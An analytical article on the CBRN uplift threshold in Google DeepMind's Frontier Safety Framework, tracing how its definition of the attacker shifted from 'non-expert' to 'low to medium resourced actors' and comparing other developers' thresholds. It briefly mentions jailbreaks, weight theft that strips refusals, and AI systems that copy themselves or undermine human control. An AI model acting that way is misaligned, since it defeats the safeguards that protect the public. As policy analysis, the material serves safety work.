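# Google DeepMind's CBRN uplift threshold and the "low-resourced actor"

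## The threshold and its wording in each version

The Frontier Safety Framework is Google DeepMind's published set of rules for detecting and handling severe risks from its most capable models, above all the Gemini family. The rules are based on critical capability levels (CCLs), the levels of ability at which a model without added safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. One of them, CBRN uplift level 1, concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. Roughly, a model reaches this level once it could help attackers with limited means enough to increase the severe harm they would be expected to cause without it. "Uplift" means the increase in what someone can achieve with a model compared with what they could achieve without one.

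Google has rewritten the threshold's definition twice. The first version, from May 2024, covered only biology and divided attackers by training into non-experts and experts. Version 2.0, from February 2025, introduced the phrase "low-resourced actor", and the definition has used "low to medium resourced actors" since version 3.0, from September 2025. Someone with money may lack training, and vice versa, so a test result under one version does not automatically apply to another.

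*Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) presented version 1.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* on May 17, 2024, as preparation for risks beyond those of existing models. This version was explicitly a pilot, which Google aimed to have working by early 2025. It followed the outline of what AI developers then called responsible capability scaling, and cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies as related. The four parts of that outline are identifying dangerous capability levels in advance, testing for them, preparing safeguards before a model reaches them, and involving outsiders where appropriate.

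The later editions keep that outline. Version 2.0 came out on February 4, 2025, along with Google DeepMind's blog post *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which said the company had already applied the rules to Gemini 2.0. Version 3.0 followed on September 22, 2025, and version 3.1 on April 17, 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, counted four editions in 23 months and found that 3.1 was still the newest on Google DeepMind's list in late September 2026.

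### What makes a capability level "critical"

To set a CCL in a field such as biological weapons, Google's researchers identify the main foreseeable ways a model could bring about severe harm. The CCL is the "minimal set of capabilities" a model would need to bring about harm in one of these ways. A model with many weaknesses can therefore reach the level if it has those few capabilities. Excelling at university chemistry is not enough if chemistry knowledge is not what holds attackers back.

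A CCL describes what a model can do without safeguards. A model may reach a CCL without the product Google releases being dangerous, because the company may have trained the model to refuse harmful requests and may monitor for misuse. Google calls the risk without safeguards "inherent" and the risk that remains with them "residual". Google wrote in version 1.0 that a model's capabilities also include whatever people could foreseeably get out of it through further training or "scaffolding", the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks.

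In version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google said that it had chosen its CCLs conservatively and that it was unclear how far they would translate into real-world harm. The two later editions omit this caveat. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, the post that announced version 3.0, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote instead that the company had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that warrant the strictest handling. The change matters when comparing results across editions, because Google described the levels as cautious early warnings in early 2025 but as markers of critical threats by that autumn.

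### From test to release

Under version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google carries out a critical capability assessment before it first releases a new model outside the company. The assessment centers on early warning evaluations, which test how close the model has come to each critical capability level in the attack scenarios produced by Google's threat modeling. The testers give the model scaffolding, extra computing time and other aids because outside users will also build systems with such aids.

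Below each CCL is an alert threshold, which signals that a model may reach the CCL before the next assessment. If the imaginary model crosses it, Google examines how near the CCL is, with internal and external experts as needed, and draws up a response plan. If the model is far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable, the plan may consist only of moving the alert threshold. Otherwise it consists mainly of deployment and security mitigations. Deployment mitigations guard against misuse of the released model by training it to refuse, monitoring its use, closing accounts, verifying users, and finding and patching "jailbreaks", the tricks that get around a model's refusals. Security mitigations protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, against theft and tampering. Both are necessary because someone who steals the weights can remove the refusals and run the model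 outside Google's monitoring.

If further analysis shows that the model has reached the CCL itself, Google tests the deployment safeguards with automated evaluations and red teams (people who try to break them), and estimates the residual risk. It also writes a safety case, an assessable argument that the safeguards have reduced the severe risk to an acceptable level. An internal governance body reviews both, and general release is allowed only if that body finds the residual risk acceptable. Monitoring continues after release and may lead Google to revise the safety case. If a later version of the model shows a large enough gain in capability, Google repeats the assessment.

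Google has a good deal of discretion in this sequence. For misuse risks such as CBRN, it requires the deployment mitigations only for release outside the company, so a model at the CCL may be used and developed internally without them. A small group of trusted testers may receive a model before any full assessment if the governance body accepts the risk. When judging residual risk, Google may also consider what competitors have released, reasoning that its own release adds little risk if an equally capable public model has weaker safeguards. It may also give the weights less protection than the edition recommends if it judges the existing protection adequate. When a model reaches a CCL, Google must therefore make and defend a judgment, and it acknowledges that such judgments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". They depend heavily on how clearly the CCL's definition specifies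 what to look for.

### The definitions side by side

Version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) introduced the current wording of the CBRN level, and version 3.1 added a second, lower level. The table breaks each definition into its parts, with Google's words in quotation marks.

| Version and level | Date | Domain | Actor | Kind of help | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, Bio amateur enablement level 1 | May 17, 2024 | Biosecurity | "non-expert" | Significantly enabling the actor to develop "known biothreats" | Greater ability to cause "severe harm compared to other means" |
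| 1.0, Bio expert enablement level 1 | May 17, 2024 | Biosecurity | "expert (i.e. PhD or above)" | Significantly enabling the actor to develop "novel biothreats" | Possible "incident of high severity" |
| 2.0, CBRN uplift 1 | February 4, 2025 | CBRN | "low-resourced actor" | Significant assistance with "dual-use scientific protocols" | "substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event" |
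| 3.0, CBRN uplift level 1 | September 22, 2025 | CBRN | "low to medium resourced actors" | "uplift in reference scenarios" | "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| 3.1, CBRN uplift level 1 | April 17, 2026 | CBRN | "low to medium resourced actors" | "uplift in reference scenarios" | "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| 3.1, CBRN uplift tracked capability level | April 17, 2026 | CBRN | "low to medium resourced actors" | "uplift in reference scenarios" | "material risk" of attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm" |

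The term "low-resourced" does not occur in version 1.0, so describing the original framework as a rule about low-resourced actors reads a later phrase into it. Google chose to classify people by what they knew when it wrote about biological attacks, though it described actors by their resources elsewhere in version 1.0. It referred to "well-equipped bad actors" in connection with autonomous AI systems and to "well-funded adversaries" who might try to steal model weights.

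Google argued in the text that many biological threats are out of reach for non-experts because they lack knowledge of what could do harm, how to acquire it and how to misuse it. By supplying that knowledge, it said, a language model could expose society to attacks by "malicious amateurs".

Version 2.0 replaced that attacker and dropped the mention of training. It describes the help as assistance with "dual-use scientific protocols", meaning laboratory procedures that can serve either legitimate research or an attack. The new wording is more specific about the help and the harm, but less specific about the person. For the harm, "mass casualty event" conveys scale better than "severe harm".

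The cyberattack levels changed in a similar way in the same edition. Version 1.0 had a level for models that could enable "an amateur" to carry out sophisticated attacks. Version 2.0 replaced it with a level for models that cut the cost or resources of a high-impact attack by an order of magnitude, and explained the new level by reference to "fairly well-resourced threat actors". The move from skill to resources therefore extended beyond CBRN and looks like a general change in how Google modeled attackers, though the company did not announce it as one. The closest the document comes is a line under future work, which mentions that Google has updated its CCLs "and underlying threat models" since version 1.0.

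### Biology becomes CBRN, and the expert level disappears

Of the four kinds of CBRN weapon, version 1.0 covered only biological ones. Google listed chemical, radiological and nuclear risks as candidates for inclusion and added that Google DeepMind was already running evaluations for them outside the framework. *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework*, a commentary on the first version, contrasted this narrower scope with OpenAI's policy, which dealt with CBRN risks in general. The commentator thought biology was the scarier field, because of how it scales and how easily an AI might enable it, but held that a developer would have to check the other three as well. Version 2.0 put all four under a single level with a single definition.

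One drawback of the merger is that a single definition has to fit very different kinds of weapon. "Known biothreats" and "novel biothreats" had marked a real division within biology, but neither phrase applies easily to nuclear material. The later definitions don't name any type of weapon. In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google described the domain as CBRN "information risks", which at least makes clear that the concern is what a model can tell or explain to people.

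The other change, which drew almost no comment, was the removal of the expert level. Version 1.0 had given experts their own level because, as Google put it, a very small number of biological agents could cause harm of exceptional magnitude. If a model helped a specialist enhance one of these agents or discover something comparable, the chance of a very severe attack or accident could rise. The worry was that an expert with a capable model might do something nobody has done before, which is different from the worry that an amateur might manage what trained people can already do.

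Version 2.0 omits the expert level without explanation, although a footnote explains the removal of the first edition's Autonomy domain, which covered models able to acquire resources and run copies of themselves. According to the footnote, most of the advanced risk now falls under the section on misalignment. For misuse, the company's threat models suggested that no heightened deployment safeguards were necessary and that a moderate level of security would be enough. Google DeepMind's accompanying post listed three main updates (recommended security levels, a more consistent procedure for deployment safeguards, and an approach to AI systems that deliberately undermine human control) but mentioned neither the expert level nor the new description of the attacker.

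The deletion narrows what the rule covers. Under version 1.0, a model would have reached the expert level if it gave no useful help to people of limited means but helped a specialist in a well-funded laboratory devise a new biological threat. On a plain reading of version 2.0, the same model reaches no CBRN level because the specialist is not low-resourced, even though a well-equipped expert has the best chance of turning a new idea into a weapon. The wording might still cover an expert who is short of money, since it sets no upper limit on skill.

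Later editions contain a possible defense of the change. Explaining its recommended security level in version 3.0, Google wrote that low to medium resourced actors are the ones "likely to experience the most CBRN uplift". If so, a test designed around them is the most sensitive test available, and a model that gives them little uplift will probably give others little too. But Google did not offer the remark as a defense of the change, and it does not fully answer the worry from 2024, because other actors might do more damage with less help. A specialist may need very little from a model, perhaps the solution to a single hard problem, and Google had created the expert level because a small step at that end could matter a great deal.

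Google has left room to add a higher CBRN level. The current level is still numbered 1, and in version 2.0 Google mentioned "higher CCLs within existing domains" among possible additions. No version so far has included a CBRN level 2.

### The version 3.0 rewrite

Version 3.0 changed every element of the definition except the domain. "Low-resourced" became "low to medium resourced", which adds better-equipped attackers and so partly makes up for the loss of the expert level, although nobody outside the company can tell how much. "Uplift in reference scenarios" replaced the dual-use protocols. A protocol is a laboratory procedure, whereas a reference scenario is a whole attack that the developer has imagined in advance, and a model could provide uplift at any point in it, including planning. The new phrase therefore covers more types of help, but only if the help bears on a scenario that Google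 has chosen.

Version 2.0 required that a model "significantly assist" its user and produce a "substantial increase" in ability. Version 3.0 also drops these words of degree and sets the threshold by the size of the harm, requiring only that the uplift lead to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm accounts for both the likelihood and the severity of an attack, and a footnote specifies that the comparison is with a world without generative AI. The phrase about severe scale also appears in version 3.0's levels for cyberattacks and for harmful manipulation, a domain new to that edition, so the weapons-specific definition has been replaced by a general one for misuse.

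Version 3.0 lists the dates of earlier versions but not what changed, so the announcement is the only place to look for a reason. In it, Flynn and colleagues wrote that the framework addresses risks in proportion to their severity and that the sharper definitions are meant to identify the threats that most need strict governance. They did not comment on the new description of the attacker.

For testers inside Google, a written scenario with a particular attacker, plan and estimated toll may well be a more exact standard than "a mass casualty event", because they can ask how much further the attacker would get with the model's help. But the version 3.0 definition is harder to apply from outside the company. An independent biologist could read the 2025 wording about protocols and mass casualties and form an opinion on whether a given model met it. To do the same with version 3.0, the biologist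 would need the scenarios, which Google does not publish.

### The tracked capability level in version 3.1

Version 3.1 keeps version 3.0's definition of CBRN uplift level 1 word for word. Google raised the security it recommends for models at that level and added a lower level, the tracked capability level (TCL). *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, treats these as the two main changes. Flynn and colleagues wrote in an April 17, 2026 update to their announcement of the previous autumn that TCLs are meant to spot "potential less extreme risks sooner".

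The CBRN TCL concerns the same low to medium resourced actors and the same uplift in reference scenarios as the CCL, but sets a lower bar for harm. It requires a "material risk of CBRN attacks" whose harm could be "significant but not severe", whereas the CCL requires additional expected harm at severe scale. A model that helps only well-resourced experts falls outside both.

Version 3.1 adds requirements for models that have reached the TCL but not the CCL. Under version 3.0, Google deemed a model that had reached no CCL acceptable for further development and release with respect to severe risk. Ordinary safeguards still applied, but the framework required nothing more. Under version 3.1, a model at the TCL must have deployment mitigations and a residual risk assessment before general release, and the governance body must find the remaining risk acceptable. These requirements are lighter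 than those at the CCL, since Google requires a safety case only at a CCL, sets alert thresholds only for CCLs, and recommends no particular security level for the CBRN TCL.

The change log in version 3.1 refers to "CBRN TCLs" in the plural, but, as Rijo pointed out, the body of the text defines only one. This small inconsistency may just be loose drafting. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) uses the new level, with separate headings in its CBRN chapter for the CCL and TCL assessments.

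### Terms without definitions

Version 3.1 was also the first edition with a glossary, which runs to about three pages and defines procedural terms carefully. It has entries for frontier models, each risk domain, the three kinds of threshold, the several kinds of assessment, safety cases, and response plans. Under its definitions, two versions of a model count as the same model if their base capabilities come mainly from the same original training run.

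Google does not define the CBRN level's terms "low resourced" and "medium resourced", in the glossary or elsewhere, and gives no figures for money, staff or equipment. It comes closest in its reasoning about security, where it says such actors are unlikely to be as capable of stealing model weights as a certain class of hacking group. Their ability to steal weights is a poor guide to what they could do in a laboratory.

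"Reference scenarios" has no entry either. Google states that it has developed specific scenarios for each risk domain but doesn't describe any. Withholding some detail is reasonable, because a detailed account of a plausible attack could help an attacker. That reason hardly applies to a general description of the attacker's budget, the number of scenarios, or which of the four kinds of weapon they involve.

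The most important gap in version 3.1 is that Google gives no measure of "severe" harm, such as a number of casualties or a sum of money. According to the glossary, a CCL marks a heightened risk of severe harm, and a TCL marks a heightened risk of harm that is "significant but not severe". The two CBRN levels share an actor and a type of help, so the boundary between them depends very largely on the word "severe". That boundary determines whether Google must make a safety case before releasing a model.

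## "Low-resourced" and "low-skill" compared

Google has not defined "low-resourced", so the term could describe an attacker who lacks resources (money, equipment, materials, helpers and time) or one who lacks skill, meaning both scientific knowledge and the ability to apply it in a laboratory. The two shortages often go together, because money pays for training and trained people tend to work in well-equipped places. But a wealthy person may have no laboratory experience, and a microbiologist who loses a job still has the skill but no longer has the equipment.

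### Knowledge and laboratory know-how

Scientists can write down part of what they know, such as facts, instructions and explanations of why an experiment went wrong, and a language model can pass that on. The rest is tacit knowledge, which Rodriguez, Mak and Admans describe in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* as what people learn only by doing the work and developing an expert's feel for it. They compare it with cooking, where owning a good recipe book does not make someone a great chef. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives complex laboratory processes as an example of tacit knowledge. It concedes that tests of a model are often "highly uncertain proxies for actual harm", especially where such knowledge matters.

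Researchers disagree about how far a lack of tacit knowledge protects the public. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and their co-authors argue that biosecurity professionals risk relying on this protection too heavily. They draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience at SecureBio, a biosecurity organization. They point out that people use “tacit knowledge” to mean any know-how that any experiment requires, and say the simplest route to biological misuse takes only foundational laboratory skills.

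In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, an essay for the research organization RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) make a similar argument from historical cases. One is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. They warn that safety assessments that count on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. A single success is weak evidence, because failed attempts leave fewer traces and making an explosive differs from growing a pathogen, but it does show that a lone attacker overcame the barrier in at least one field.

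A third piece of evidence comes from Rodriguez and colleagues, who reviewed the transcripts of a 2025 laboratory trial with novices and found that the language models had frequently given them wrong advice. Missing tacit knowledge was therefore not the only thing holding the novices back. They also found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice than those from mid-2025. So a better model can lower the barrier for a novice whose practical skills have not improved.

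Tacit knowledge also ties skill to resources. People acquire it by practicing, which takes a lab bench, supplies, free time and enough money to fail repeatedly. Unlike a poor novice, a rich one can pay for all of these, so an attacker's money matters more when the attack depends more on practiced skill.

### Four attackers

Combining the two shortages gives four cases.

| | Short of money, equipment and helpers | Well supplied with them |
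|---|---|---|
| Little or no training | Poor novice | Rich novice |
| Training and laboratory experience | Trained scientist with little money | Funded group with some trained members |

How much a model helps an attacker depends on which shortage is stopping them. Information removes the obstacle for someone who has a laboratory but does not know what to do in it, but it changes little for someone who already knows what to do and can't get the materials.

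A calculation with invented figures illustrates the pattern. It assumes that an attack succeeds only if the attacker both obtains the means and gets the science right, that the two are independent, and that the model raises only the chance of getting the science right. The overall chance of success is then the product of the two probabilities.

| Attacker | Chance of obtaining the means | Chance of getting the science right, without and with a model | Overall chance, without and with a model |
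|---|---|---|---|
| Poor novice | 10% | 10%, then 50% | 1%, then 5% |
| Rich novice | 90% | 10%, then 50% | 9%, then 45% |
| Trained scientist with little money | 10% | 80%, then 90% | 8%, then 9% |
| Funded group with some trained members | 90% | 60%, then 80% | 54%, then 72% |

The rich novice's chance of success rises by 36 percentage points, the funded group's by 18, the poor novice's by 4 and the trained scientist's by 1. The real chances are surely far lower, but the ranking is still informative. Both novices become five times as likely to succeed, but the poor one still poses little danger because they have no laboratory.

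That order depends on how scarce the means are. If an attack needs only cheap, widely available supplies, the poor novice's chance of obtaining them approaches the rich novice's, and the model helps both about equally. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), which covers one of the company's reasoning models, treats scarcity as an obstacle, naming access to restricted tools and materials as a bottleneck. It adds that an attacker also needs specialized knowledge and skills.

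### Two historical attackers

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, had an estimated wealth of hundreds of millions of dollars or more. It recruited university-trained scientists, bought equipment through companies it controlled and built its own facilities. Its biological program caused no known deaths, but its chemical program led to attacks in 1994 and 1995, including one on the Tokyo subway, that killed about 20 people and injured thousands.

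Aum failed with biological weapons but did great harm with chemical ones, despite having the same money for both. This suggests that something other than funding held back its biological work, and a lack of expertise was probably part of the reason. If so, Aum resembled the rich novice in biology even though it employed scientists. A single label such as "expert" can therefore be misleading, because a group can be skilled in one kind of weapon and unskilled in another.

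The FBI concluded that a very different kind of attacker sent the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. It identified him as a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefense laboratory and said he had acted alone. He died in 2008, before any trial, and a National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. On the FBI's account, the attacker had decades of training and was not rich, but his job gave him access to equipment and materials that few people could have bought.

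His case shows that the word "resourced" is ambiguous. He was a trained scientist with little money of his own, but through his employer he was better equipped than almost any private group. Google doesn't specify whether access through an employer counts. It should, because an attacker's chance of success depends on the resources they can use, whoever owns them.

Neither Aum nor the suspected letter-writer was an untrained person with a small budget. Both cases predate language models, so neither is evidence of how much a chatbot would have helped. It is hard to see what one could have taught the suspected letter-writer, who specialized in the material used in the letters, but Aum's biologists had more to learn.

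### Three readings of "low-resourced"

"Low-resourced" could have three meanings. On a material reading, it refers only to money, equipment, materials, helpers and time, regardless of what the person knows. On an all-means reading, it covers everything an attacker can draw on, including expertise. On a novice reading, it is a loose synonym for "untrained". All three readings give the same result for the poor novice and the funded group, but they differ on the other two attackers.

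| Attacker | Material reading | All-means reading | Novice reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor novice | Low-resourced | Low-resourced | Low-resourced |
| Rich novice | Not low-resourced | Depends on how much money offsets ignorance | Low-resourced |
| Trained scientist with little money | Low-resourced | Depends on how much skill offsets poverty | Not low-resourced |
| Funded group with some trained members | Not low-resourced | Not low-resourced | Not low-resourced |

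The material reading is the most literal, and some of Google's usage supports it. The cyberattack entries in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) refer to "individuals with limited expertise" in one place and "fairly well-resourced threat actors" in another. The company evidently had separate words for skill and means when it chose "low-resourced" for CBRN. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro also lists "threat actor profiles" and "resource levels" as separate features of the scenarios behind its test questions.

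But if "low-resourced" refers only to material resources, it fits poorly with the help that version 2.0 describes, assistance with "dual-use scientific protocols". A trained scientist with little money can often follow such protocols already, and having them explained would not provide the money for a laboratory. People need significant help with a protocol mainly when they do not understand it or have never carried out anything like it. The definition makes more sense if the attacker lacks expertise as well as money.

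The Deep Think card also supports this reading. Summing up earlier outside tests, Google DeepMind wrote that its models often fell short on the "consistent and verified details" a low-resourced actor would need to carry out an attack. An expert can spot errors in a protocol and fill gaps, so someone who needs every detail to be right lacks that expertise.

Google moves between terms in a way that supports the novice reading. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind reached a conclusion about "low to medium resourced threat actors" after considering evidence that included a laboratory trial with "novice threat actors". It also cited outside testers' findings about "less technically trained users" as consistent with its own. If low-resourced people and untrained people were entirely separate groups, findings about one would have little bearing on the other.

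The industry has read the phrase that way too. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) summarizes the rules of the forum's member companies, which include Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. It quotes Google's "low-resourced actor" wording and counts it among slight variations on one threshold, which concerns people "with limited scientific expertise". The forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), published a month later, gives the example of "low-skilled actors" building weapons once restricted to "well-resourced states". That contrast treats skill and resources as if they were a single scale.

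Still, it is hard to defend treating "low-resourced" as strictly equivalent to "novice". Google used "non-expert" in version 1.0 and then dropped it, which would be odd if it meant to keep the same attacker. Other people designed the laboratory trial and chose the wording of the outside tests. Google may simply have used the best evidence available, which at the time concerned novices.

The all-means reading fits the record best. It explains why help with a protocol would matter to a low-resourced actor, and why a trial with novices is relevant but doesn't settle the question. It also matches the task Google gave the experts who tested Deep Think, which was to examine every stage of an attack according to what a low-resourced actor would need. Google's view that low-resourced actors are unlikely to steal model weights fits too, because such theft takes hacking skill or the means to hire it.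 The drawback is that this reading gives no rule for actors who have money but little skill, or skill but little money, so testers have to decide how much of one makes up for a lack of the other.

### Why define the attacker by resources?

Even on the all-means reading, Google's choice of word is puzzling. The problem comes out most clearly as a short argument:

1. A chatbot supplies knowledge. It does not supply materials, equipment or practiced hands.
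2. It therefore helps most where a lack of knowledge is the binding constraint.
3. A capability level should describe the attackers whom a model helps most toward severe harm.
4. The level should therefore describe attackers by what they do not know, rather than by what they cannot afford.

The "non-expert" level in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) rested on much the same reasoning. In the invented figures above, the attacker who gains most is the rich novice, whom a literal rule about low-resourced actors would leave out.

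The opening premise is slightly too strong. The Frontier Model Forum includes help with acquiring materials and equipment among the abilities that may show a model has crossed the biosafety threshold. Information about how to obtain materials can ease a shortage of them, even if the model supplies none. The premise is weaker still for a model that can operate laboratory equipment. OpenAI's policy has a higher level for a model that, once connected to tools and equipment, could produce a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. For an ordinary chatbot, though, the premise is close enough to true that the argument still needs an answer.

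One answer is that knowledge saves money. A person who understands the work needs to hire fewer experts, wastes fewer supplies on failed attempts and finishes sooner. A model that provides such knowledge for the price of a subscription is worth most to someone who could not otherwise afford it. Some of Google's findings fit this account. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind wrote that the uplift it identified was concentrated in saving time, which is itself a resource.

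The answer works less well for the rich novice, because it assumes that wealthy attackers can buy expertise and so have little need of a model. But a specialist asked to help with mass murder may refuse or go to the police. A chatbot with no effective safeguards removes that risk, so it gives a wealthy attacker something that money cannot easily buy. The savings argument is a good reason to include poor attackers in the definition, but not to exclude rich novices.

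Another answer is that resources are easier to rank than skill. Budgets and staff numbers run from small to large, but a person skilled in one field may be a beginner in another, as a nuclear engineer may be in virology. After version 2.0 merged the four kinds of weapon, "expert" would have raised the question of which field, which "low-resourced" avoids.

This would be a good reason if Google had published such a ranking, but it has not. Skill-based definitions are crude, but they can at least refer to qualifications that outsiders recognize, as Google did when it described an expert as "PhD or above".

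The most persuasive defense of Google's wording is that far more people have small budgets than large ones, so AI that helps less-resourced actors could enable more people to do severe harm. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers concentrate on cases where AI could give these actors capabilities that only a few well-resourced ones had before. But far more people also lack scientific training than have it, so the same reasoning supports a rule about novices just as well. Together, the answers justify counting resources alongside knowledge but not replacing knowledge with resources, which is another reason to prefer the all-means reading.

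### What "medium" adds

Google changed "low-resourced" to "low to medium resourced" in version 3.0, which enlarged the set of attackers under every reading but added different people under each. On the material reading, it added moderately funded people and groups, whatever their training. On the novice reading, it added people with some training, such as a science degree. On the all-means reading, it added both mixed cases, the rich novice and the trained scientist with little money, because each has one advantage and one shortage. The change therefore fixes much of the problem that a narrow rule about low-resourced actors would create.

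What counts as "medium" depends on what is at the top of the scale. If the scale covers only private individuals and groups, Aum Shinrikyo would rank near the top, and "medium" would exclude it. A wealthy cult could well be medium-resourced if the scale also includes national weapons programs. Such a term can extend to states, as in Anthropic's policy, where one level concerns "moderately resourced state programs" that have expert teams. Google probably means smaller actors, since Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) assumes that these actors have only limited ability to steal model weights.

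The wording also leaves open whether a model must help every attacker in the range. A model might give a modestly funded team real uplift while doing nothing for a poor novice. The natural reading, and the only one that makes sense as a safety rule, is that helping any attacker in the range is enough, so adding "medium" makes the level easier to reach. If a model had to help all of them, the change would make the level harder to reach, since poor novices are the hardest to turn into a serious threat.

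### How other developers describe the attacker

Most other developers describe the attacker by skill. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of 12 companies as of December 2025. Anthropic's policy at that date, version 2.2, set its main CBRN level at significant help for people "with basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)". Anthropic also refers to "people with basic STEM backgrounds" when it explains its precautions to the public.

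OpenAI's policy, also in its second version, set its "High" level at meaningful help for "novice" actors in creating known biological or chemical threats. It defined a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", so OpenAI's novice knows more than the everyday word suggests. Neither company's definition is exact, but a tester can recruit people who meet either one, which is harder to do for "low to medium resourced actors".

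Anthropic also once specified its attacker's means. The Frontier Model Forum recorded in May 2025 that Anthropic's assessment assumed rich novices, people with funding and up to a year to spend but no specialized expertise at the start. Because these attackers could pay for what they needed, knowledge was their main constraint, and the assessment tested a model where it could make the most difference. Google's February 2025 wording, applied literally, would instead have limited the attacker's money and left skill unspecified.

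Meta's policy describes attackers by both resources and skill. METR quotes scenarios from it that involve "small cells of low or moderate skill actors" and others that involve "a well-resourced group of high-skill actors". A reader can place these attackers in the table of four cases without guessing, though the labels don't specify amounts of either.

The forum combines the two ideas differently. In its account of the consensus, a model crosses the critical threshold when it meaningfully reduces "the expertise, resources, or time" that low-skill actors have traditionally needed to create biological threats. Here skill describes the person, while resources and time are among the things the model saves. This resolves most of the puzzle about Google's wording, because the definition can cover a model that saves an attacker money without specifying that the attacker is poor. Google's version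 2.0 described the person as "low-resourced" and did not mention savings, although its cyberattack level in the same document was about cutting "cost/resource" needs.

### Trained attackers may gain less but be closer to success

All these definitions focus on weaker attackers, which some biosecurity researchers consider a mistake. They argue that novices could improve enormously with AI and still fail, while experienced people gain less but start much closer to success, so a little help may be enough.

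Another invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that an attack has ten steps, all of which must succeed. A novice with a 50 percent chance at each step succeeds overall about once in a thousand attempts. If a model raises the chance at each step to 60 percent, the novice's overall chance grows sixfold but reaches only 0.6 percent. If the model raises a trained attacker's chance at each step from 90 to 93 percent, the attacker's overall chance rises from 35 to 48 percent. The trained attacker improves much less at each step, but it would take about 27 such novices to add as much danger.

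The comparison reverses if the attack is simple. With two steps instead of ten, the same improvements raise the novice's chance of success from 25 to 36 percent and the trained attacker's from 81 to 86 percent. The argument about experienced actors is therefore strongest for long and difficult projects. If Jia and colleagues are right that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only foundational skills, novices deserve more attention than the ten-step example suggests.

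The claim that trained people gain less is uncertain. In a 2024 OpenAI experiment, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about planning a biological threat, some with GPT-4 and some with only the internet. Access to the model raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. In Anthropic's more recent tests for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 on written plans with a model's help and 0.37 with the internet alone, though even the best of those plans was not fully workable. Written plans are easier than laboratory work, but these results don't support the idea that experts gain little from a model.

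OpenAI and Microsoft both have a separate level for experts who develop new threats, as Google did until 2025. Google's current definition could still cover an unemployed microbiologist, but probably not one who works in a well-equipped laboratory.

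## What counts as uplift to severe harm

The rest of the definition of CBRN uplift level 1 sets out how much a model must help these attackers, the baseline for measuring that help, and how much harm must follow. Since version 2.0, the baseline has been attackers who have no generative AI. Google kept that baseline in version 3.0 but rewrote the parts about help and harm.

### From one attacker's ability to expected harm

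Under version 2.0, Google asked whether a model could give a low-resourced actor a "substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event". A tester could answer by comparing a hypothetical attacker's ability with and without the model. The number of such attackers and the share who want to kill didn't affect the answer. Google used a self-replicating weapon as an example in a footnote, so it probably had harm on the scale of an epidemic in mind.

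The word "substantial" is also vague, as is similar wording across the industry. The Frontier Model Forum found in May 2025 that all the thresholds it surveyed required "significant," "meaningful" or "material" uplift, which left each developer to judge how much uplift was enough.

Version 3.0 uses expected harm instead, so a 1 percent chance of 10,000 deaths counts as 100 expected deaths. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind wrote that its assessments had focused mainly on "model capability in isolation" and that it now considers real-world harm more directly. A model can therefore provide real uplift and still fall short of the level, and the company judged that the time savings it found in Gemini 3 Pro were such a case.

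The new test is stricter than the old one in some cases and looser in others. Under version 2.0, a model reaches the threshold if it greatly improves a single low-resourced attacker's chances of success, even if hardly anyone would ever use it that way. A model that helps each attacker only slightly reaches the version 3.0 threshold if there are enough attackers or their attacks would be deadly enough.

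A drawback of version 3.0 is that it requires estimates that testing a model can't provide, such as how many people would attempt an attack. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind based these estimates on published research, case studies, expert surveys and its own experts' judgment. It acknowledged that the estimates were very uncertain, and said it used them to rank scenarios and indicate the rough size of the harm.

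### A worked example

A simple formula shows what goes into such an estimate. It is an illustration, not Google's published method:

Added expected harm = number of attempts × change in the chance of success × harm per successful attack

The table applies it to two groups of attackers, with invented figures throughout.

| | Low-resourced group | Medium-resourced group |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 100 | 5 |
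| Chance of success without the model | 0.01% | 10% |
| Chance of success with the model | 0.1% | 14% |
| Change in the chance of success | 0.09 percentage points | 4 percentage points |
| Deaths per successful attack | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Added expected deaths per year | 90 | 2,000 |

The model makes the low-resourced attackers ten times as likely to succeed, but this adds only 90 expected deaths a year (100 × 0.0009 × 1,000). The medium-resourced attackers become 1.4 times as likely to succeed, which adds 2,000 (5 × 0.04 × 10,000). Low-resourced attackers would have to make more than 2,200 attempts a year to add as much. The difference in death tolls explains only part of the gap, since the medium-resourced group would still add 200 expected deaths a year if each successful attack killed 1,000 people.

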